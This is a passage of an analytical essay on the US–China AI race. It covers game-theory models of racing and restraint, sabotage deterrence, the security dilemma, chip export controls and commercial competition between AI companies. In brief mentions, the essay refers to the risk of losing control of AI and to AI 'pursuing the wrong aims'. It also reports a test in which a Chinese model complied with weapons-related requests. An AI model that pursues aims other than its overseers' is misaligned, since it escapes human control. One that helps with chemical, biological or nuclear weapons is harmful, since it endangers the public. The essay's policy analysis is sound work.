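| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Both states race only if they are fairly evenly matched. Against a rival that pauses, a state with equal capabilities can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. A state far ahead can raise its chance only from 95% to 99%, which isn't worth a 15% risk of catastrophe.

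Roussel and colleagues describe preemption as dominant near parity, but a mutual pause is harder to sustain with a small gap than at exact parity. Evenly matched states can sustain one once the cost of catastrophe reaches 1.6, but with a small gap the cost must reach 2.8. The laggard is harder to restrain because it can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing while the leader pauses. At exact parity, both racing and pausing are stable over a wide range of costs.

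By early 2025, Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones. A large American lead would have allowed the United States to pause even if China did not. The narrow gap helps explain why the United States hurried, but it does not show whether the two countries faced a problem of preemption or one of trust.

Restraint is easier if winning matters less. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. The required cost also depends on the assumed risk, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15% after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecast for human extinction is closer to 5%. A 5% risk would raise the required cost to 2.9, and a 30% risk would lower it to 0.6. The required cost changes less than the risk does because, in this model, a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed.

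If two closely matched states each considered defeat as bad as extinction, the extra harm from catastrophe would be 0 for both, and they would always race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear something close to this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Katzke and Futerman also treat defeat as being as bad as extinction, but they reach the opposite conclusion because, in their argument, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody is defeated. A state that fears losing above all would gain much less from a pause that only makes the eventual winner's system safer.

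### Sabotage as a third choice

A state that can't trust its rival to hold back might try to stop it. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry more intense. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repetition can support restraint. Root finds that room for cooperation can emerge as dangers accumulate from people misusing AI, AI pursuing the wrong aims, or dangerous systems spreading.

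Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat works only if a state expects to avoid sabotage by not racing, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

The threat of sabotage can change the game even if sabotage isn't certain to succeed. In Abraham and colleagues' model with c = 10, accelerating alone is worth 66, compared with 60 for mutual restraint. If successful sabotage reversed the countries' positions, the one that accelerated would get 34 and its rival 66. Accelerating alone would then be worth less than 60 if sabotage had more than a 19% chance of success, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Above 50%, a country would do best to hold back and rely on sabotage even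 when its rival accelerates. These figures leave out the cost of sabotage and the risk that it leads to war.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a system of mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could disrupt them. States might begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supply chains. This would probably be safer than an arms race, but a state might still build a dangerous AI.

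In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a state in a race tries to slow only its rival. They leave open whether physical attacks would remain a last resort. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive attacks also apply here, because a threat won't deter anyone if nobody expects the state to carry it out.

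If the threat of sabotage had been an effective deterrent, it should have discouraged both countries from building large, visible data centres in the 2020s. Both built them, so either the threat was not credible or neither government thought the other was making a bid for dominance.

### Why racing doesn't reveal the game

Both states can end up racing in either game, so the speed-up in the United States and China neither refutes nor supports the argument that restraint was possible. A model that allows both racing and restraint cannot explain why the states raced without an account of what each expected the other to do.

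The models show how pessimistic those expectations had to be. In Abraham and colleagues' coordination game with c = 30, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to do the same, so a country that has no idea what its rival will do and puts the chance at 50% should accelerate. With c = 100, it should accelerate only if it thinks its rival is more than 84% likely to accelerate. If a government was in such a game, took the danger very seriously and still raced, it must have been almost sure that its rival would race too.

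Once companies in both countries were building advanced AI, each government could easily be sure that the other country was racing. By then, each was deciding whether to leave a race already under way. In either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, a state that stops while the other continues usually ends up worse off. A race that starts early can therefore last even if both governments later recognize the danger and would prefer that both stop.

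A state's response to its rival's restraint is better evidence of which game it is playing than whether it races. A state convinced that its rival will hold back also holds back in a coordination game, but races ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues think China may already have been holding back. They find that it was not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, even though its companies were building highly capable models.

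If American leaders knew that China was not racing and raced anyway, they were not behaving as they would in a coordination game. But if they wrongly believed that China was racing, the two countries may have missed an equilibrium that both preferred. Rendall and colleagues warn that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because China may feel compelled to race if Americans act as though it already is.

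## Security competition between the two states

A government that only wants to be safe may still speed up AI research out of fear. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be meant for attack.

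If the United States and China were in a security dilemma over AI, each could have raced without wanting to dominate the other. That would help explain why each expected the other to race, which is an assumption in the game-theory models.

### Fear and other motives

States also compete out of greed, for prestige, and for profit. A greedy state wants to gain at its rival's expense even when it is already safe. A state that seeks prestige wants to come first even if the achievement has no military use. In ordinary economic rivalry, each country wants a larger share of the market, but it can still benefit when the other grows richer.

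The difference between fear and greed matters because a frightened state relaxes when its rival becomes less threatening, whereas a greedy one takes advantage. Jervis warns against mistaking either motive for the other. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a statesman with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War.

A government's stated goal of dominating AI doesn't always reveal its motive, which may be greed or a belief that only the leading state can be safe.

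According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI comes close to meeting the second condition. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often identical. Inspectors checking the military uses would also have to look into a country's economic secrets.

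It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that, on current evidence, AI may favour defence, which would make the security dilemma milder. But leaders act on what they believe, and Mueller argues in the same collection that a state might attack a rival's AI project because it feared the AI would enable a disarming strike, even if no AI could.

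The dilemma is also worse when a state might not survive being cheated. A state that can survive a rival's head start has time to see what the rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet head start, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a permanent advantage see a rival's lead much as the supporters did.

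Fear can also narrow the choices that officials consider. In 1903, a British army memorandum discussed a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. Tan's comparison of leading with following also leaves out the possibility that neither state goes ahead.

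### Reaction to a rival or domestic drive

Two countries can arm at the same time without reacting to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began studying the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote two equations that help separate the possibilities. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, presents them, the arms of two countries, x and y, change at the rates

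dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b measure fatigue, the pressure to slow down as arms become more expensive. The constants g and h represent grievances that lead a country to arm regardless of what arms its rival has.

Suppose that a and b are 0.4 and that g and h are 2. If neither country reacts to the other, each settles at 2 / 0.4 = 5 units of arms. If k and l are 0.2, each settles at 10, so reaction accounts for half of the total. If k and l are 0.5, reaction outweighs fatigue and both countries arm without limit. In general, this happens when kl is greater than ab.

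The equations are hard to test because domestic drive can produce the same growth as rivalry. If each country starts with 10 units of effort and increases its effort at a yearly rate of 0.3 times its rival's, both grow by about 35% a year. If each country instead ignores its rival, but its own success attracts enough money to increase its effort at a yearly rate of 0.3 times its own, both grow by exactly the same amount.

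To tell whether American growth is a reaction to China or has domestic causes, one would need an event that affected only one country. If China's effort suddenly halved, for example, American growth would also halve at first if it were a reaction, but would otherwise not change.

Smith finds little evidence that the equations describe military spending reliably. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most countries between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear.

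Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the equations for AI. One would be hard to make because the record is short and the result would depend on whether x and y measured money, chips or what the models can do. A technical breakthrough can also push both countries in the same direction. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) found a dramatic shift in each country's choice of research topics around 1990, long before American officials spoke of an AI race with China.

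American investment surged in 2025 while Chinese investment was only recovering, which suggests that American investors were not simply reacting to Chinese investment. They could have been reacting to Chinese models instead, especially the one DeepSeek released in January 2025, but American investment had begun to rise the year before.

A country can also arm because new technology makes its old equipment obsolete, even if it has no particular rival. SETA's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Dynamics* (2024), a book on the US–China rivalry, draws on three models by the political scientist Barry Buzan, which attribute arming to reaction to a rival, to domestic structure and to this technological pressure. All three may have contributed to the acceleration of AI research.

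### What the explanation predicts

If security competition drove the acceleration, four things should be true:

- Each government's moves follow its rival's moves.
- Officials give the rival as their reason.
- The state directs the effort or pays for much of it.
- Both countries seek the same prize.

The second test is the weakest, because anyone who wants public money or less regulation has a reason to cite a foreign threat. The third matters most for the speed of research, because a frightened government can accelerate research only by acting to speed it up or by declining to slow it down.

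### The American record

American officials began to treat AI as a contest with China in the late 2010s. China published its national AI plan in July 2017. In a speech that November, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* includes the speech and the commission's creation in a timeline of how companies used the race to resist regulation.

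US defence officials' language hardened over the next few years. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the senior defence official Michael Griffin said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. By 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's head of procurement, was warning about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

In its final report of March 2021, the commission described an "AI-accelerated competition". AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* cites this phrase as an attempt to create urgency. The commission wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, to reach $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The government did not follow the spending recommendation, and growth in federal AI spending slowed.

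In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but should keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October, the Commerce Department banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It said China was using such chips to develop weapons and military decision systems. That summer, Congress had also passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized American chip factories and barred the recipients from building advanced ones in China.

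The clearest official call to race for AGI came in November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and the comparison implies a programme that the state funds and runs.

A secret state project to build AGI would probably have alarmed China more than a company's data centre does, because the data centre has a commercial use. Jervis observes that states worry most about a rival's facilities when those have no commercial value, since the rival can then want them only for military reasons.

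The Trump administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, described a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its main measures were to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. Companies would do the research and pay for most of it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) notes that the government defined the race as economic and technological, and had removed the previous administration's rules to move faster.

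Trump was still describing AI as a race in September 2026. After the head of Anthropic and others called for a slower pace, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), members of Congress from both parties agreed that the United States must not lose the AI race or let regulation get in the way. One House Republican said at a hearing that the United States was "in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules.

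The US government clearly cited its rivalry with China, but its role in directing AI research was limited. It restricted China's access to chips and removed obstacles for American companies. It did not run the research and funded at most a small part of it.

### The Chinese record

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were to keep up with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

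American successes helped prompt China's AI plan. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match made a great impression in China. That October, the White House published a national strategy for AI research. The Chinese plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and noted that other major countries were treating it as important to their national security.

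The plan had economic and social aims as well as security ones. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to be worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030, and related industries to be worth far more. It also wanted AI to improve health care, education and the running of cities. Someone who feared China could read the plan as a bid for supremacy, while someone else could read it as industrial policy. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* records that some Americans took it as the start of a new technological competition.

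At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology that would lead the next industrial transformation, and said that China must keep its key technologies in its own hands. At another in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and software, a strong focus on applications, and systems to warn of and respond to AI's risks. Three months later, he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Xi would probably have worried less about excess investment if he had wanted to reach AGI as fast as possible.

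The main recent policy is AI Plus, which Premier Li Qiang introduced in March 2024 and the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents in use in more than 70% of the targeted areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The targets cover AI adoption and set no date for reaching AGI.

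On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its action plan, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy describes the proposal as Beijing's response to the plan, and as a move to challenge the institutes that Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. The timing is consistent with that reading, but Li was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai, and officials are very unlikely to have drawn up the proposal in three days. They may still have been responding to earlier American policy.

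### Chip controls as action and reaction

The struggle over chips is the best evidence that the two governments react to each other. The table lists its main steps.

| Date | American move | Chinese move |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment to make them | |
| May–July 2023 | | Bars chips made by the US company Micron from key infrastructure and announces controls on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
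| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first rules | |
| May 2024 | | Sets up a third state chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) |
| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory chips and sales to 140 more companies and other bodies | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day later |
| April–September 2025 | Blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows sales in return for a share of the revenue | Discourages companies from buying Nvidia chips |
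| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers | |

China's export ban came a day after new American controls and was plainly a reaction to them. The chip fund is a less certain case, because China had set up similar funds in 2014 and 2019, before the 2022 controls. In Richardson's terms, China already had a domestic drive to make its own chips, and the controls added a reaction.

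This sequence fits the pattern of a security dilemma well. The United States restricted China's access to chips to protect itself from the Chinese military, but hospitals, factories and online shops use the same chips. China therefore had reason to see the controls as an attack on its economy. China's efforts to stop relying on American chips then gave American officials reason to worry that they were losing leverage over Chinese AI.

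But many of these moves, though driven by real fear, slowed AI research down. The American controls were meant to hold China back, and they had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. When China later discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips, it gave up short-term speed to become less dependent on a rival.

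The later American changes are harder to explain by fear alone. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening, including the H200 decision, as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Officials gave the strategic reason that Chinese developers would remain dependent on American technology. But the government also asked for a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales, which suggests a commercial motive. The United States would be unlikely to sell these chips to its rival if it believed that a few months' lead in AGI would decide its survival.

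### What China is trying to achieve

If China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, while the United States wants to reach superintelligence first, the two states have different goals, and American fear would be based on a misreading of China.

Several facts support this view. AI Plus sets targets for adoption, and Xi has repeatedly emphasized applications. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of those actors believe the story and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

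Other evidence suggests Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean "artificial general intelligence". Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a first step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

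Each side has an answer to the other's evidence. The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. Wu and Liang speak for companies, which may promise superintelligence to attract investors or talented staff. Conversely, China might emphasize adoption because it lacks the chips to compete for AGI, and might start competing once it has enough. A secret project would also leave little trace in published policy.

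The chip shortage is unlikely to be the whole reason. AI Plus is named after Internet Plus, a 2015 policy to spread the internet through the economy, and the 2017 plan already emphasized adoption. Both of those earlier policies predate the 2022 controls. A project on the scale of those at the leading American companies would also be hard to keep secret, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give.

The evidence best supports the view that China's government puts adoption first, while its leading companies want AGI and officials let them pursue it. This should reassure Americans only partly. If those companies succeeded, the state could take over what they had built. A country that used AI throughout its factories and armed forces could also become a more dangerous rival without reaching superintelligence first.

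### One race or several

Some analysts reject the idea of a single race. The consultant Paul Triolo expects the US–China contest to produce many losers and no winners (*A Costly Illusion of Control*, 2025, cited in Rendall et al.). An article cited by Kreps and colleagues distinguishes five races between the two countries. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

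In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) also denies that there is one race, because most countries can get good enough AI without building the most advanced models themselves. For the United States and China, however, Späth considers the race "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most computing power and the most talented researchers will help decide which country dominates the world.

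Another of Späth's findings weakens that claim. Models that anyone can download have regularly caught up with the leading ones within months. If this continues, being first will bring only a short advantage. Späth recognizes that the pattern may end if companies find better ways to stop others from copying their models.

Military use is the best evidence that the security competition is more than a story told by companies. According to Späth, the Pentagon's Maven system, running on Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's software, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In earlier tests, a team of 20 using Maven had matched the work of a 2,000-person unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such results give a government good reason to fear a rival with better AI, whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

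Claude is a commercial product, so the example also shows why the two countries struggle to reassure each other. When an American company improves a model for programmers, it may also improve a weapon, and China can't tell which the company intended. But these military gains came from systems that already existed, so they give a state a reason to keep up with its rival, but not to risk extinction to be first.

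### When the state that is behind takes risks

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a highly hostile state close behind its rival will cut corners on safety. In their model, two states learn about a technology step by step. Each can wait until it fully understands the technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The last option gives a state the best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of disaster.

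The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Their enmity, e, is how much each would mind the other's victory. It lies between 0 and 1, so both states consider a disaster worse than defeat.

A simplified version shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it has one last chance to act before its rival wins safely. If it deploys now, it has a 15% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of achieving nothing, in which case the rival wins. Deploying is worth −0.05 − 0.8e, and waiting is worth −e. The state should deploy if

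0.2e > 0.05,

which means an enmity above 0.25. If it were further behind and had only a 3% chance of winning, it should deploy only if its enmity were above about 0.63.

In the full model, a laggard willing to gamble takes fewer risks once it catches up, because it can then reach the same performance more safely. But if the laggard prefers to wait, the danger rises when it catches up.

In this model, safety research can increase the total danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is somewhat higher, the state that is behind may prefer to wait. A small improvement in safety can therefore lead it to use a technology it would otherwise have left alone. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the danger.

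If the model is right, chip controls could make China's behaviour either safer or more dangerous. They might push China so far behind that taking risks would be pointless, or they might leave it close enough to take those risks while making it more hostile. Since Chinese AI models have stayed within months of American ones, the second possibility deserves more concern.

The model covers when states deploy a risky technology, not how much they spend on research, and it assumes that both states see the danger. If Chinese leaders are not trying to win a race for superintelligence, their e for that race is low, and the model predicts that they will be cautious.

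### How much of the acceleration rivalry explains

The timing counts against security competition as the main cause in the United States. Officials were already warning about China in 2018, and the first chip controls came in 2022, so rivalry alone can't explain why the acceleration began only in 2024.

Rivalry may have mattered more by discouraging regulation. Without the fear of China, Congress might have passed laws that slowed the companies down. This is plausible, since members of both parties cited China as a reason for light regulation, but it is hard to prove. The Biden order on AI safety that Trump revoked in January 2025 required companies to report their safety tests but did not limit how fast they could work. Many American politicians also opposed regulation for reasons unrelated to China.

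In China, security competition explains the state's actions better than it explains the achievements of the best-known companies. It accounts for much of the push to make chips at home, especially after 2022. But AI Plus is mainly an economic policy, and the hedge fund High-Flyer, not the state, paid for DeepSeek's models. US export controls may have encouraged Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips, though they would have had reason to cut costs anyway.

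Security competition explains the export controls, China's drive for independence and part of the US government's reluctance to restrain American companies. It accounts for only a small part of the money and research behind the American acceleration, and for a larger but unmeasured part of China's.

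## Competition between companies and their use of the China argument

Companies and their investors paid for most of the American acceleration. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete for the same customers, engineers and capital, and they would have reason to hurry even if no other country were building advanced AI. On this view, commercial competition caused the acceleration, and talk of a race with China mainly helped companies get what they wanted from Washington.

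### A race without a foreign rival

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how fast three American companies would go if they competed only with each other. The scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, is the same one Gan used to find the value of a month's pause.

Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and the company decides how much goes to capability research. If nobody causes a catastrophe, each company ends up with a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3 for leading the market. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three companies.

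Two forces make the companies go faster than they would if they decided together. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each company bears only part of the danger it adds. If one company delays by a month, all three become safer, so two-thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals, but it bears the whole loss from the delay itself. The second is that arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A year's head start over two evenly matched rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%.

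For a single company, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% of what it expects to gain. Of this, 0.25% comes from getting the money sooner, at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. The company will therefore accept another month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0275. A month's delay by all three would lower it by three times as much. The companies therefore stop speeding up when the value of a month, for the industry as a whole, reaches

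Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If the three companies decided together, the contest would give them no reason to hurry, because one of them would win the prize whatever their pace. They would keep slowing down until another month's delay lowered the hazard by only 0.0025.

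The table shows the results for two levels of danger, a 75% and a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Some of the figures are calculated from Gan's formulas.

| | High risk: months taken | High risk: chance of catastrophe | Low risk: months taken | Low risk: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 | 75% | 18 | 25% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% | 33 | 10% |
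| Each company bears all the danger it adds | 37 | 33% | 37 | 8% |
| Common rule for all three | 69 | 6% | 48 | 4% |

In the high-risk case, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. How much of that reduction comes from removing the contest between companies depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the reduction. If each company first has to bear all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. In the low-risk case, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

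The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. A company that bears a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance of winning the prize.

The common rule maximizes the companies' joint profits without counting what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. In the high-risk case, each company's expected value would be more than three times as high under the rule as in the race. In the low-risk case, it would be about a fifth higher.

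No company can achieve this outcome alone. If one company slowed to the common pace in the high-risk case, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and the slower company's chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%.

The common pace is also unrealistic, because taking 69 months would require the companies to devote less than a thousandth of their computing power to capability research. If they could delay by only 12 months, perhaps because a foreign rival would otherwise overtake them, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. In this account, China did not start the American companies' race, but it limits how far they could slow down together.

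### How much the contest explains

Gan inferred the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. Gan assumes that racing companies devote half of their computing power to capability research, then sets the contest at the strength that would lead them to choose that share. The contest's contribution is therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality leave unexplained, which would include anything else that makes companies hurry, such as a founder's ambition.

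Impatience could explain much of the racing attributed to the contest between companies. The discount rate of 3% a year is low for investors in risky young companies. At 20%, discounting and the externality would together account for 0.05 of the 0.0825, leaving 0.0325 for the contest instead of 0.075. At 33%, the companies would race just as hard even if speed had no effect on who won.

The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an assumption. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives it, along with the 18 months and the three companies, "for the sake of example". The contest explains less of the gap when catastrophe is less likely. Removing the contest first closes 35% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and none of it when the chance is about 12%. Below that, discounting and the externality are enough to push capability research above half of all computing power.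 A company that accepted the 5% to 10% typical of surveys of AI researchers would therefore race even without the contest.

The model's assumed research share of 55% may be too low. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may have gone to safety work or internal use. If racing companies devoted 75% of their computing spending to capability research, the chance of catastrophe in the high-risk case would be 79%, and the share of the gap due to the contest would hardly change.

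The model shows that commercial competition could produce a race the competitors would rather avoid, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the actual acceleration came from that competition.

### More companies and a bigger prize

Competition also speeds up AI development when the industry's resources are fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts resources from safety towards speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

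In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power. In the high-risk case, increasing the number of companies from two to four cuts the time they take from 28 months to less than 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. The model divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the total risk also rises with the number of companies, at least up to five.

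The models differ on whether one company's caution leads others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to safety. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and with the numbers used here, a small slowdown by one company has almost no effect on the others.

The companies were already rivals before research sped up in 2024, so competition alone doesn't explain the acceleration, but a growing prize for market leadership could. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the companies in Gan's model would devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research and take 29 months instead of 18. The leading companies' revenue more than tripled in 2024, which must have made market leadership look more valuable. A growing prize fits the timing better than rivalry with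 China does. But the revenue growth was partly a result of the acceleration, because better models increased revenue.

### Pressure from investors

A company that spends more than it earns has to keep its investors' confidence. CNAS (2026) examined how AI companies are trying to become profitable and concluded that their strategies could raise or lower customers' demand for safety. For example, a bank may pay extra for a secure model, while the makers of a chat app may care more about new features.

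Long-term commitments make slowing down expensive. OpenAI's contract with Oracle requires it to pay for computing whether or not it has a new model to sell. Gan reports that Anthropic warned investors it could be left with leased or specialized infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

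The fall came too late to explain the acceleration, but it could either slow the race or speed it up. Companies with less capital can buy fewer chips. But investors who want their money back sooner are in effect using a higher discount rate, which makes companies race harder in Gan's model.

### Competition among Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies also compete with one another, but they have much less money than American ones. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Chinese developer Zhipu raised roughly $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. In the same article, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are racing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

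Chinese AI companies' commercial interests do not always match government policy. The government wants China to stop relying on American chips, but Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028*. This suggests that the two companies cared more about keeping up with competitors than about independence from American chips, although officials may have tolerated the arrangement.

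Gan's reasoning implies that Chinese companies should race harder because there are many of them, but less hard because the prize is smaller. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites an outside test from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 complied with requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it is not a neutral judge. Competition may have reduced their safety work, but so may small budgets or weaker public pressure.

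In Gan's model, companies that immediately published everything they learned about capabilities would slow to the common pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, but releasing a finished model reveals much less than full publication would. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have also begun to keep their best models to themselves.

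### How companies used the race with China

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies invoked a race with China and what they asked for when they did. Transformer's article, by one of the four, draws on the paper. The table lists examples from the article, plus a 2019 statement from AI Now Institute.

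| Date | Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Told the Senate that limits on innovation, for example in facial recognition, would leave America behind China | Light regulation after a privacy scandal |
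| 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook | Warned that Chinese technology companies did not face the same scrutiny | Less pressure over the company's size and power |
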